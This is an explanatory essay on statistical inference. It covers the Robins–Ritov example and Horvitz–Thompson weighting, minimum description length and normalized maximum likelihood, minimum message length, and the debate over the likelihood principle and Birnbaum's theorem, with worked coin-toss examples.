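James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published the best-known example of this kind in 1997. Robins and Wasserman (2012) describe a simplified version in *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner*. Researchers want to know the proportion ψ of a population that has some condition. They know a long list of characteristics x for each person, perhaps 100,000 numbers, but testing for the condition is expensive, so they test each person with a probability π(x) that they choose and never set below some small positive number. They do not know θ(x), the probability that someone with characteristics x has the condition.

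The standard frequentist answer is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which weights each tested person by 1/π(x):

ψ̂ = (1/n) Σ YᵢRᵢ / π(Xᵢ),

where Yᵢ is 1 if person i has the condition and Rᵢ is 1 if the researchers test that person. Suppose that half of 10,000 people have a 90% chance of being tested and a 90% rate of the condition, and the other half have a 10% chance of being tested and a 30% rate. The true proportion is 60%. The researchers test about 4,500 people from the first half, of whom 4,050 have the condition, and 500 from the second, of whom 150 have it. The raw proportion among those tested is 84%. The weighted estimate is (4,050/0.9 + 150/0.1)/10,000 = 60%, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points.

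The known probabilities π(x) are constants in the likelihood, so they cancel from the posterior unless the prior for θ depends on π. A Bayesian who assumes a single rate for everyone gets 84%. One who gives every combination of characteristics its own independent rate, with a uniform prior, is nearly certain that the overall rate is very close to 50%. Almost no combination occurs twice, so the data provide little information about the rest of the population, and the average of a huge number of independent uniform rates is very close to 50%. This prior also implies near certainty that people likely to be tested have the same average rate as people unlikely to be tested, which is false here.

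Robins and Ritov proved that no estimator that ignores π can be uniformly consistent, so no sample size guarantees that such an estimator gives a good answer for every possible θ and π. If π is unknown, no estimator is uniformly consistent, as Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014) explain in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*. *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021) points out that the proof uses an adversarial case at each sample size, with finer patterns as the sample grows. A Bayesian who ignores π may therefore still succeed eventually for one fixed θ. That could take an impossibly large sample when there are so many characteristics, since splitting only 20 of them in two gives more than a million groups.

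The economist Christopher Sims offered several Bayesian answers, which Robins and Wasserman summarize. One was to assume that θ(x) is smooth, so that people with similar characteristics have similar rates. Robins and Wasserman reply that with thousands of characteristics the assumption must be so strong that it introduces a large bias. Sims also showed that a Bayesian could discard the original data, keep only the values YᵢRᵢ/π(Xᵢ), and model them so that the posterior mimics the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Robins and Wasserman agree that this works, as does a prior for θ that depends on π in the right way, but they call such methods "frequentist pursuit" and ask why anyone would bother. Robins had proposed a similar compromise in 2004, in which the Bayesian sees only a summary of x that depends on π.

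Letting θ depend on π can be justified, however. People who design surveys usually have reasons for testing some groups more than others, and those reasons may be related to the condition. In the example, a Bayesian who estimates separate rates for people with a 90% and a 10% chance of being tested gets 90% and 30%, and so 60% overall, with a standard error of about 1 point, slightly better than Horvitz–Thompson. Robins and Wasserman answer that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian who already knows the designer's beliefs about θ learns nothing more from π, and so must treat the two as independent. This is a strong argument against someone who really believes that θ and π are independent, but few analysts could be sure that π tells them nothing about θ.

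The Horvitz–Thompson estimator can be exactly right on average and still give an absurd estimate for every possible sample. *Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2026) retells Debabrata Basu's story of a circus owner who wants to know the total weight of 50 elephants but will weigh only one. His statistician selects Sambo, an average elephant, with probability 99/100 and each of the others with probability 1/4,900. If the draw selects Sambo, the estimated total is 100/99 of Sambo's own weight. If it selects Jumbo, the largest, the estimate is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

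Datta and Polson see the remedy as another case of Stein's paradox, in which accepting a little bias reduces the total error. They compare the usual weighted estimators with two Bayesian ones. One groups people by their probability of selection and smooths the results, and the other uses a hierarchical model. Their proof that the Bayesian estimates are consistent assumes that the chance of being tested is unrelated to anything else about a person, so it doesn't cover the difficult case, where π and θ vary together.

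More recent methods deliberately put the sampling probabilities back in. *Robust Semiparametric Inference for Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (2025) starts from the posterior of a flexible regression model and corrects each draw using estimated probabilities of observation. The design of the study can also make the problem milder. If every person in the example had a 50% chance of being tested, the raw proportion would be 60% and ignoring π would do no harm. Andrew Gelman and Larry Wasserman, Robins's co-author, agreed in a 2013 exchange that randomization makes a posterior less sensitive to the prior, as Gelman recorded in *Progress! (on the understanding of the role of randomization in Bayesian inference)*.

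## Choosing the model that compresses the data most

Minimum description length requires a code, whereas Bayesian inference requires a prior belief. Before any data arrive, one can calculate how well a code would perform on every possible data set. The modern version of the method uses this to choose the code with the best worst-case performance. Rissanen and others took almost twenty years to develop this version after his first paper on the method.

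### Two-part codes

Rissanen's 1978 paper used two-part codes, which state a parameter value and then record the data with the code for that value. The only sensible code length for the data is −log₂ p(data | θ). Grünwald shows that with any other length, the method can settle on the wrong hypothesis however much data there are. Encoding the parameter is harder because a continuous parameter has infinitely many values, so sender and receiver must agree in advance on a list of values that have codewords. Here are three possible lists for the 12 tosses with 9 heads. Within each list, all codewords have the same length.

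| Values of θ on the list | Bits for θ | Bits for the tosses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1/12, 2/12, …, 1 | 3.70 | 9.74 | 13.44 |
| 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 | 3.17 | 9.84 | 13.01 |
| 0.05, 0.3, 0.7, 0.95 | 2.00 | 9.84 | 11.84 |

Compared with the longest list, the shortest needs 0.11 more bits to encode the data but 1.70 fewer to encode the parameter. It is also the only list under which the biased coin's total is below the fair coin's 12 bits, so the choice between the two models depends on which list the analyst draws up.

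The precision of the estimate suggests how finely to encode the parameter. After 1,200 tosses there are 1,201 possible frequencies of heads, and naming one takes 10.2 bits. But for a coin with θ = 0.75 the standard error is 15 times the gap between neighbouring frequencies, so they are too close to tell apart. If the listed values are about one standard error apart, their number grows in proportion to √n instead of n, which halves the code length to roughly ½ log₂ n bits per parameter.

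If the list of distributions can change freely with the sample size, two-part MDL can overfit no matter how much data there is. For each n, someone could list only the distributions that each predict one particular sequence with certainty, with codewords all of the same length. MDL would then always choose the distribution that gave the observed data a probability of 1. Grünwald reports that if the code stays fixed, two-part MDL is consistent for many kinds of model, whatever the code, but this is little help with a sample as small as 12 tosses.

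### One code for a whole model

Two-part codes also waste codewords, because they can describe the same data in several ways. With the list of 13 frequencies, the sender could state 9/12 and then the tosses, or state 8/12 or 10/12 and use a slightly longer code for the same tosses. Adding up the probabilities that correspond to all these descriptions gives a single code with no separate codeword for θ, which takes 11.60 bits instead of 13.44.

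Modern MDL therefore gives each model one distribution over all possible data sets, called a universal distribution, and prefers the model whose distribution gives the observed data the shortest code. The marginal likelihood is one example, and the 11.60 bits come from a marginal likelihood with 13 equally probable values of θ. Another universal distribution forecasts each outcome from a smoothed estimate based on the earlier ones, which avoids the infinite log loss that maximum likelihood forecasts can have. For a coin, forecasting heads with probability (heads so far + ½)/(tosses so far + 1) gives exactly the same code length as the marginal likelihood under Jeffreys' prior.

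Grünwald and Roos explain why this protects against overfitting. The probabilities in one distribution add up to 1, so a model that can fit many sequences must spread its probability over them. The nested models that maximum likelihood could not choose between can now be compared on nearly equal terms. The last column uses uniform priors throughout.

| Model | Free parameters | Best fit in hindsight (bits) | Bayesian code (bits) |
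|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 12.00 | 12.00 |
| Same chance of heads on every toss | 1 | 9.74 | 11.48 |
| Chance depends on the previous toss | 3 | 7.64 | 11.98 |
| Chance depends on the previous two tosses | 7 | 4.85 | 11.49 |
| Any distribution over the 4,096 sequences | 4,095 | 0 | 12.00 |

The best fit improves by 12 bits from top to bottom, but the Bayesian code length changes by no more than about half a bit. It is a hundredth of a bit shorter for the model with one parameter than for the model with seven, so these tosses give no reason to choose between them.

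### Normalized maximum likelihood

No code can record every sequence of twelve tosses as briefly as a code based on the coin that fits that sequence best. The highest likelihood is 1 for twelve heads or twelve tails, and 0.00117 for each sequence with 9 heads. Over all 4,096 sequences, the highest likelihoods add up to 5.04, but the Kraft inequality allows a total of at most 1.

The regret of a code is the number of extra bits it uses on some data compared with the best-fitting parameter chosen in hindsight. In 1987 the information theorist Yuri Shtarkov found the code with the smallest worst-case regret. It divides each highest likelihood by the total:

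p_NML(x) = p(x | θ̂(x)) / Σ_y p(y | θ̂(y)).

Here θ̂(x) is the maximum likelihood estimate for the data x, and the sum runs over every data set y that might have occurred. The formula gives the normalized maximum likelihood (NML) distribution. Its regret is the logarithm of the denominator, which for the coin is log₂ 5.04 = 2.33 bits for every sequence of tosses. Any other distribution gives at least one sequence a lower probability than NML does, because both sum to 1, and its regret on that sequence exceeds 2.33 bits. NML therefore has the smallest worst-case regret of any code.

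The logarithm of the denominator is the parametric complexity of the model. The NML code length is therefore the code length under the best-fitting parameter plus the parametric complexity. Rissanen made the NML code length the centre of MDL in 1996. *Theory as data compression* (2026) gives a further reason for its central place: the parametric complexity depends only on which distributions the model contains, not on a prior or the scale of the parameter.

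The next table compares the codes on sequences with 6, 9 and 12 heads, with the best-fitting coin as a benchmark.

| Code | 6 heads (bits) | 9 heads (bits) | 12 heads (bits) | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 12.00 | 12.00 | 12.00 | 12.00 |
| Best-fitting coin in hindsight | 12.00 | 9.74 | 0.00 | – |
| Bayes, uniform prior | 13.55 | 11.48 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| Bayes, Jeffreys' prior | 14.15 | 11.89 | 2.63 | 2.63 |
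| NML | 14.33 | 12.07 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

The observed tosses had 9 heads. NML keeps the fair coin by 0.07 bits, and the Bayesian codes drop it by 0.11 and 0.52 bits. These margins are too small to be convincing, but the rules behave quite differently over many experiments. NML drops the fair coin only after at least 10 heads or at least 10 tails, which a fair coin produces 3.9% of the time. Both Bayesian codes drop it after at least 9 of either, which a fair coin produces 14.6% of the time. But NML detects a coin with θ = 0.75 in only 39% of experiments, and the Bayesian codes detect it in 65%. NML achieves its good worst case, on sequences that are all heads or all tails, by using longer codes for the sequences in between.

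### What parametric complexity counts

A model with a single distribution has a parametric complexity of zero. For a model with finitely many distributions, Grünwald shows that the sum inside the logarithm equals the number of distributions minus the probabilities of mistaking each for one of the others. Suppose a model contains only the fair coin and the coin with θ = 0.75. After 12 tosses, maximum likelihood mistakes the fair coin for the biased one 19% of the time and the biased coin for the fair one 16% of the time. The sum is therefore 1.65 and the complexity is 0.72 bits. As the number of tosses grows, both error rates approach zero and the complexity approaches 1 bit, the number of bits needed to identify one of two coins.

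Models with a continuous parameter contain infinitely many distributions, but a given sample can distinguish only so many of them. For a well-behaved model with k parameters and a large sample of size n, the parametric complexity is approximately

(k/2) log₂(n/2π) + log₂ ∫ √|I(θ)| dθ,

where |I(θ)| is the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. With one parameter the formula has a simple reading. The standard error near θ is 1/√(nI(θ)), so √n ∫ √I(θ) dθ is the length of the whole parameter range measured in standard errors. For the coin the integral is π, so 12 tosses give a range of 10.9 standard errors. Dividing by √(2π) gives 4.3, against the exact sum of 5.04. The approximate complexity is 2.12 bits instead of 2.33. At 1,200 tosses it is 5.44 bits against an exact 5.46.

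Complexity grows with the logarithm of the sample size, while a real difference in fit grows in proportion to the sample. Encoding 1,200 tosses with 900 heads takes 974 bits with the best-fitting coin and 1,200 with the fair coin, so 5 bits of complexity hardly matter.

The integral also separates models with the same number of parameters. Grünwald gives an example from psychophysics, where Stevens's model gives the perceived brightness of light of intensity x as ax^b, and Fechner's gives it as a ln(x + b). Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt simulated many samples of four observations each from Fechner's model, and Stevens's model fitted 67% of them better. Stevens's model can produce more shapes of curve, so it has the higher complexity, and MDL selects Fechner's model when both fit equally well. The popular criterion BIC keeps only the (k/2) log n term of the complexity, so it penalizes both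 models equally. The full approximation requires far fewer parameters than observations.

### Infinite complexity and luckiness functions

Even a simple model can have infinite parametric complexity. One example is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean μ. For a single measurement z, the best-fitting mean is z itself, so the highest density is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, whatever z is. The integral of this constant over all possible measurements is infinite. For coin tosses, the corresponding sum is finite because there are finitely many possible sequences.

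One repair is to consider only measurements between −K and K, which makes the sum 2K/√(2π). The complexity is then 3.00 bits for K = 10, 6.32 for K = 100 and 9.64 for K = 1,000. For a measurement of 2.5, using the best-fitting mean instead of μ = 0 shortens the code by 4.51 bits. MDL therefore selects a free mean if K is 10 and a mean of exactly zero if K is 100. Grünwald and Roos find such boundaries unsatisfactory because it is unclear where to put them. Rissanen suggested encoding K as well, in rough steps, so that the range adapts to the data. This adds few bits, but the code is still shorter for measurements near whatever point the user has labelled zero.

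The general repair is a luckiness function v(θ), which weights the parameter values:

p_v(x) = max_θ p(x | θ)v(θ) / Σ_y max_θ p(y | θ)v(θ).

For continuous data, the sum becomes an integral. Any non-negative weighting v works if it makes the denominator finite, and it need not add up to 1 as a probability distribution must. *Foundation of Calculating Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Continuous Probability Models* (2024) treats a hard boundary as the special case in which v is 1 inside the chosen range and 0 outside.

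For the normal mean, take v(μ) = exp(−μ²/200), a bell-shaped weighting with standard deviation 10. The denominator is √101, or about 10. The regret is only 3.3 bits if the measurement is near zero, but 9.8 bits if it is 30. The user is lucky when the measurement falls near zero, hence the name.

The data can also supply the weighting if the user sets aside the first few observations and takes their likelihood as v. With two measurements, this gives the second a normal distribution centred on the first with variance 2. A flat prior gives the same forecast, and the user no longer has to choose an arbitrary width. Grünwald and Roos recommend this method as a default for models with infinite complexity. However, the observations set aside no longer count as evidence, so if the only measurement is 2.5, no data remain for comparing the models.

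### A prior under another name?

For the normal mean, the MDL arithmetic matches the Bayesian arithmetic. With the bell-shaped weighting, p_v is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 101, which is the marginal likelihood under a normal prior with standard deviation 10. The Bayes factors of 2.2 and 0.23 from priors of width 10 and 100 are therefore MDL results too, and MDL has the same problem with the choice of width. Vitányi and Li, in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, describe MDL as in a sense replacing an unknown prior with a fixed probability that depends on the coding. In their idealized version, the code for a hypothesis is the shortest computer program that describes it, which no general method can find.

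In large samples there is a broader match. For a well-behaved model the Bayesian code with prior density w has a regret of about

(k/2) log₂(n/2π) + log₂ √|I(θ̂)| − log₂ w(θ̂).

Substituting Jeffreys' prior, w(θ) = √|I(θ)| / ∫ √|I|, cancels the terms that depend on θ̂ and leaves the approximate parametric complexity, so this prior has nearly the smallest worst-case regret. The proof covers exponential families, which include the coin, normal and Poisson models, and applies only when the estimates stay away from the edges of the parameter range. For an unbroken run of heads, the Jeffreys code is 0.30 bits longer than NML after 12 tosses, and the gap approaches half a bit as the run continues.

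However, NML is not in general a Bayesian method. Barron, Roos and Watanabe (2014), in *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation*, looked for priors that reproduce it exactly. Their simplest example has three outcomes and three distributions, (1/2, 1/2, 0), (0, 1/2, 1/2) and (2/7, 3/7, 2/7). Each outcome has a maximum likelihood of 1/2, so NML gives each a probability of 1/3. The only weights on the three distributions that produce this result are −2/3, −2/3 and 7/3. These weights are legitimate for calculation, but they can't represent degrees of belief because two of them are negative.

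For coin tosses, Barron and colleagues found ordinary positive priors that reproduce NML almost perfectly, but a different one for each number of tosses. As a result, NML forecasts depend on how long the experiment will run. After one head, the forecast probability of another is 0.80 if the experiment stops at two tosses and 0.78 if it stops at 12. A Bayesian with a single prior gives the same forecast in both cases. In *Horizon-Independent Optimal Prediction with Log-Loss in Exponential Families*, Bartlett, Grünwald and colleagues (2013) proved that, among exponential families with one parameter, the best strategy can ignore the length of the experiment only for the normal, the gamma and one less familiar family. For those three, it coincides with Bayesian prediction from Jeffreys' prior.

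The two methods can also weigh evidence differently when models overlap. Shiffrin, Chandramouli and Grünwald, in *Bayes Factors, Relations to Minimum Description Length, and Overlapping Model Classes*, point out that the Bayes factor adds up prior times likelihood over a model's parameter values, whereas NML with prior weights takes the largest such product and then normalizes. In their example of a ten-trial experiment, a small model allows success probabilities of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and a large one allows all eleven values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If there are 0, 1 or 2 successes, the best-fitting value belongs to both models, so they fit equally well and NML favours the small model by the same factor of 2.3 in all three cases. With equal weights within each model, the Bayes factor is 3.6 for no successes and 2.0 for two. This is more sensible, since no successes are stronger evidence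 of a low probability than two are.

Shiffrin and colleagues recommend deleting the shared values from the larger model. With no successes, the factor then becomes 59 under NML and 110 under Bayes. With two successes, it becomes 2.2 under NML and 3.2 under Bayes. The advice is reasonable for deciding whether a probability is low or high, but it changes the question for someone who wants to know whether the restriction to low values is worth making.

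Grünwald and Roos's main defence is that a model's weight in MDL need not express a belief that the model is true. A Bayesian who gives a model a high prior probability considers it likely to be true, or at least considers it best to act as if it were. An MDL user may give a model a high weight in the hope that it will be useful. Suppose 100 variables might help to predict an outcome. A natural code specifies how many of them to use and then which ones, which takes 33 bits for a particular set of 5 and 103 bits for a particular set of 50. Someone can use this code while being nearly certain that all 100 variables matter a little, because a small sample may support good predictions from only a few of them. With more data, the larger sets improve predictions enough to make up for their extra bits.

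This is a real difference in justification. Grünwald adds that a strict Bayesian who puts a prior on a family of false models has a degree of belief of 1 in something known to be false, whereas a code can be good or bad without being true or false. But MDL has problems too when every candidate model is false. This defence of MDL is also weaker against Bayesians who average over the posterior. Someone who believes that all 100 variables matter can put a prior on their weights and average without giving up that belief, and with little data the averaged prediction may be quite simple. Bayesians can therefore favour simple predictions without a prior belief that the world is simple.

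Grünwald also claims that Bayesian statistics has no principle for choosing priors comparable to minimizing the worst-case regret, which overstates the contrast. Jeffreys' rule and reference priors are such principles, even if many Bayesians reject them. MDL does give a definite default when the parametric complexity is finite. But if it is infinite and there are too few data to set any aside, the user has to choose a width, and that choice can change which model is selected.

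### Minimum message length

Wallace's minimum message length (MML) also looks for the shortest two-part message, but it relies on a prior. *Minimum Message Length (MML)*, a summary by a proponent, calls it "a Bayesian method of inference" that favours explicit priors. According to Grünwald, MML always uses two-part codes, so it gives a parameter value along with the model. It also minimizes the expected message length, averaged over the prior, whereas NML minimizes the worst-case regret.

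Strict MML is the exact form of the method. The designer of the code sorts all possible data sets into groups and gives each group one estimate, choosing both to make the average message as short as possible. For 12 coin tosses with a uniform prior on θ, every number of heads from 0 to 12 has a probability of 1/13, and the best code has four groups.

| Heads observed | θ stated in the message | Bits for θ |
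|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.70 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.25 | 1.38 |
| 6 to 11 | 0.71 | 1.12 |
| 12 | 1 | 3.70 |

The average message takes 10.18 bits, only 0.19 more than the one-part Bayesian code. The estimates are coarse because 12 tosses reveal little about θ. Exchanging heads and tails gives an equally short code, so one optimal code estimates θ as 0.71 after 6 heads and another estimates it as 0.29. The method differs from choosing the peak of the posterior, which moves when the scale of the parameter changes. Each group of data sets has the same probability on any scale, and therefore the same code length.

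Strict MML is too hard to compute for most problems, so practitioners use approximations, most often one that Wallace and P. R. Freeman published in 1987. *Minimum Encoding Approaches for Predictive Modeling* (Grünwald, 2013) proposed two revised MML estimators that did better than Wallace and Freeman's in experiments.

MML's proponents have often cited Neyman and Scott's paired weighings in its favor, because their MML calculations gave a consistent estimate of the variance, while maximum likelihood gives half the true value. Brand (2016), in *MML is not consistent for Neyman-Scott*, traced this success to the prior. Under Jeffreys' prior, which he considers more natural for the problem, the two approximations used in those calculations converge to the maximum likelihood answer, and strict MML is also inconsistent. His result refutes the general claim that MML must find the truth given enough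 data. It is weaker evidence against MML's answer to this problem, because Berger and colleagues do not recommend Jeffreys' rule for any problem with several parameters, and an ordinary Bayesian posterior also goes wrong under the same prior.

### Doubts about parsimony

Critics of MDL question the value of simple models in a complex world. Grünwald answers that preferring them is a strategy for small samples, not a claim that they are more likely to be true. Suppose MDL is used to fit polynomials to noisy measurements of an exponential curve, which no polynomial matches exactly. It will choose a polynomial of low degree at first and higher degrees as the data accumulate, and its choices will converge to the curve.

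Andrew Gelman is dissatisfied with parsimony even as a strategy. He accepts that it guards against overfitting in models fitted by maximum likelihood or least squares. But a hierarchical model, whose parameters come from a common distribution that the data help to estimate, can have many parameters and still overfit much less. His ideal model is easy to understand but lets every factor have a small effect. Given 100 possible predictors, he would keep them all and shrink their weights instead of selecting the best five, though he concedes that selection may sometimes work better in practice.

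Part of this dispute is about what counts as simple. MDL doesn't count parameters, and a model with many tightly constrained parameters can have a short code. Among the nested models for the 12 tosses, the seven-parameter model's code is only a hundredth of a bit longer than the one-parameter model's. Gelman's objection is stronger against selecting one model and discarding the rest. The models with one, three and seven parameters have similar code lengths, but their probabilities of heads on the thirteenth toss are 0.71, 0.60 and 0.75. Reporting only the forecast of the model with the shortest code hides most of that variation.

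## Whether the plan of the experiment should count

A likelihood depends only on the data that occurred, but NML also takes into account every data set that could have occurred. Those possibilities depend on when the experimenter intended to stop. Suppose one person decides to toss a coin exactly 12 times and gets 9 heads and 3 tails. Another decides to toss until the third tail, which comes on toss 12. (The sequence used so far doesn't fit the third-tail plan, because its third tail came on toss 11.)

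Any sequence with 9 heads and 3 tails has probability θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under either plan. The 12-toss plan allows 220 such sequences, and the third-tail plan allows only 55 because the last toss must be a tail. The probabilities of the results are therefore 220θ⁹(1 − θ)³ and 55θ⁹(1 − θ)³, and their ratio is 4 for every θ. According to the likelihood principle, two results carry the same evidence about a parameter if their likelihoods are proportional, so the two people should reach the same conclusions.

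Sosa and colleagues use these numbers to show that significance tests break the principle. The p-value is the probability that a fair coin gives a result at least this extreme. Under the 12-toss plan, that is the probability of 9 or more heads, which is 7.3%. Under the third-tail plan, it is the probability of needing 12 or more tosses, which happens when at most 2 of the first 11 are tails. That probability is 67/2048, or 3.3%. At the 5% level, only the person who waited for the third tail rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

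| Result for 9 heads and 3 tails | Exactly 12 tosses | Until the third tail |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood estimate of θ | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Posterior mean, uniform prior | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Bayes factor against a fair coin, uniform prior | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| One-sided p-value | 0.073 | 0.033 |
| Lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence range | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Unbiased estimate of θ | 0.75 | 0.82 |
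| Posterior mean, Jeffreys' prior | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| NML code length | 12.07 bits | Undefined |

### Why the plan drops out of the likelihood

After each toss the experimenter either goes on or stops, so the probability of the whole record of N tosses is

p(x₁ | θ) · … · p(x_N | θ) × (probability of going on after tosses 1 to N − 1 and stopping after toss N).

If the decision to stop depends only on the tosses so far, or on something unrelated to the coin such as a budget, the last factor does not contain θ and cancels from every likelihood ratio and every posterior. *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) calls such stopping rules non-informative. If someone at the mint who knows θ tells the experimenter when to stop, the rule is informative and the likelihood has to include the decision to stop.

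*Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules* (2019) points out that the maximum likelihood estimate is the same function of the data under both plans, but its average over repeated experiments differs. If θ is 0.75, the proportion of heads averages 0.75 under the 12-toss plan and 0.68 under the third-tail plan, because short runs count as much in the average as long ones. Correcting for this gives the unbiased estimate of 9/11, or 0.82. The correction is larger than the gap between the Bayesian and maximum likelihood estimates, and it depends entirely on outcomes that could have occurred but didn't.

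The main intuitive argument for the likelihood principle is that p-values depend on the plan of the experiment. Two people could watch the same 12 tosses and report different p-values because one planned to stop at 12 tosses and the other at the third tail. Both sides agree that the plan matters before the tosses, when it determines the expected cost and precision of the experiment, but they disagree about whether it still matters afterwards.

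### NML and Jeffreys' prior

The sum of highest likelihoods in NML's denominator is 5.04 under the 12-toss plan. Under the third-tail plan the number of tosses N has no upper limit, and the sum is

Σ [(N − 1)(N − 2)/2] · (3/N)³ · (1 − 3/N)^(N−3), over N = 3, 4, 5, …

The number of sequences grows like N²/2, while the highest likelihood of each shrinks like 27e⁻³/N³, so the terms shrink only like 0.67/N. Each doubling of the largest N adds about 0.47 to the sum, which is therefore infinite. NML does not exist for this plan, although the likelihood is proportional to one for which NML is easy to compute.

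A practical experimenter would limit the number of tosses and give up if the third tail had not come by then. With a limit of 20 tosses, the NML code length for the observed tosses is 11.82 bits, which favours a biased coin over the fair coin's 12 bits. With a limit of 100, it is 12.15 bits, which favours the fair coin. The margins are tiny, but the choice of limit changes which coin is favoured, even though the third tail came before either limit was reached.

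In *An Empirical Study of MDL Model Selection with Infinite Parametric Complexity*, De Rooij and Grünwald (2018) met the same problem with the geometric model, which describes tossing a coin until the first tail. One repair, proposed by Rissanen, treats the limit on the parameter as another parameter and normalizes again. The complexity was still infinite after one round, and they did not manage a second. In their experiments comparing the geometric and Poisson models, the most dependable method was a Bayesian code based on Jeffreys' prior that used the first observation to make the prior proper.

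Jeffreys' prior depends on the plan because it is calculated from the experiment's Fisher information. *A New Look at the Classical Estimation Problem* (2026) gives the information for both kinds of plan. For the third-tail plan, it is the information in one toss, 1/(θ(1 − θ)), times the expected number of tosses, 3/(1 − θ). The prior is therefore proportional to 1/((1 − θ)√θ), which puts more weight on high values of θ and has infinite area. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) makes the same comparison with a particle physics problem, in which 10 of 100 events pass a filter, and concludes that using Jeffreys' prior violates the likelihood principle.

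Subjective Bayesians avoid this because their prior describes the coin, not the experiment. Objective Bayesians generally accept the violation. Mayo (2014), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, quotes James Berger's reply that objectivity has to be relative to a frame of reference that includes the goal of the analysis. MDL has a similar defence. The code with the smallest worst-case regret depends on the set of possible messages, which the plan determines. An MDL user who prefers to obey the likelihood principle can use a Bayesian code with a fixed prior, but loses the worst-case guarantee.

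### Birnbaum's theorem

Many statisticians who use p-values reject the likelihood principle but accept two principles that seem much weaker. Under the sufficiency principle, two results of the same experiment carry the same evidence if they have the same value of a sufficient statistic, so the order of the 12 tosses is irrelevant. Under the conditionality principle, if a random choice unrelated to θ decides which experiment to run, the evidence is the same as if the chosen experiment had been the only one considered.

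An example from the statistician David Cox is a strong argument for conditionality. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether to take 2 measurements or 1,000. Averaged over both possibilities, the variance of the mean is about a quarter of the variance of one measurement. Someone who knows they took 1,000 measurements should report a variance about 250 times smaller.

In 1962 Allan Birnbaum published a proof that sufficiency and conditionality together imply the likelihood principle. For the coin, it goes as follows.

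1. Imagine that a separate fair coin decides between the 12-toss plan and the third-tail plan. This is the mixture experiment.
2. In the mixture, 9 heads and 3 tails can arise from either plan, with probabilities ½ · 220θ⁹(1 − θ)³ and ½ · 55θ⁹(1 − θ)³. Given that one of these happened, the probability that it was the 12-toss plan is 220/275, or 80%, whatever θ is. A statistic that records the tosses but not the plan is therefore sufficient for these results, and by sufficiency both carry the same evidence.
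3. By conditionality, each result carries the same evidence in the mixture as it does in its own experiment.
4. The result of the 12-toss plan therefore carries the same evidence as the result of the third-tail plan.

The same construction works for any two results with proportional likelihoods. Birnbaum disliked the conclusion because it left no room for controlling the probability of misleading results. Mayo quotes a 1975 remark in which he blamed his formulation of conditionality for "the monster of the likelihood axiom".

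### Disputes over the proof

Mayo argues that conditionality, as Cox meant it, requires the statistician to use the plan that produced the data and ignore the mixture. In the coin example, the p-value calculated for the mixture is 0.053, the average of 0.073 and 0.033, whichever plan came up. Sufficiency equates the two results only while the statistician uses 0.053. Conditionality requires replacing it with the p-value for the plan actually used, 0.073 or 0.033, so the two results still differ. On this reading, a frequentist can accept both principles and reject the likelihood principle.

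In *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, Dawid (2014) replies that Birnbaum's conditionality principle is different from Cox's. Birnbaum's requires the inferences in the mixture and in the single experiment to be identical, without favouring either. Dawid agrees with Mayo that the likelihood principle doesn't follow from Cox's version, but thinks this doesn't affect Birnbaum's theorem. In *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, Peña and Berger (2017) add that Mayo applies sufficiency to the output of a method and conditionality to the conclusion a person finally draws, so the two principles never apply to the same thing. Mayo has described a consistent position for frequentists, but she weakened a premise rather than finding an error in the proof.

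In *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, Evans (2013) objects to how the proof chains steps together. Two students who have taken a course from the same professor have something in common, but a chain of such pairs can link students who have nothing in common. Conditionality can also link experiments that differ in ways a frequentist cares about. In his example, θ is 1 or 2 and each result is a pair of numbers. Neither number alone carries any information about θ, so a statistician may condition on either. After the result (1, 1), the maximum likelihood estimate is θ = 1. The table shows how often the estimate is correct.

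| Condition on | Correct if θ = 1 | Correct if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The first number | 50% | 75% |
| The second number | 33% | 83% |

Conditionality makes each of these analyses equivalent to the original experiment, and chaining those equivalences makes the analyses equivalent to each other. Evans concludes that Birnbaum proved only that the likelihood principle is the smallest consistent extension of the two principles. Someone can accept the principles without accepting the extension. Evans also showed that conditionality alone generates the likelihood principle, so sufficiency is redundant.

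Peña and Berger answer that if "the evidence from this result" means one definite thing, then equality of evidence must be transitive. They also note that the likelihood ratio in Evans's example is 2 under both analyses. This is a good reply to someone who believes that each result has a single evidential meaning, but a frequentist who measures evidence by accuracy over repeated experiments has no reason to believe that.

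Others would restrict conditionality. In 1970 James Durbin proposed that statisticians condition only on quantities that survive reduction to a minimal sufficient statistic, the most compressed summary that keeps all the information about θ. In Birnbaum's mixture that summary drops the choice of plan, so the proof cannot condition on that choice. Dawid finds such restrictions logically sound but ad hoc. The philosopher Greg Gandenberger has offered a new proof that, according to Evans, avoids some of the objections.

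Vos (2026), in *Strong Likelihood Principle*, rejects the principle before reaching the proof. He defines the likelihood as a function of distributions, not of parameter values. On this definition, the two plans involve different distributions that share the label θ, and comparing them is like treating 50 Canadian dollars and 50 US dollars as equal because the numbers match. The principle then applies only within a single experiment. The analogy is weak for the coin, because θ is its chance of landing heads under both plans.

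### What the computer-checked proof settles

Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026), in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, restated the theorem in terms of procedures, which are rules that turn an experiment and its result into an output such as an estimate, a p-value or a posterior. They proved their results in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Any procedure that gives the same output for results linked by conditionality also gives the same output for all results with proportional likelihoods, because at most four conditionality steps connect any such pair. Respecting sufficiency alone is a strictly weaker requirement.

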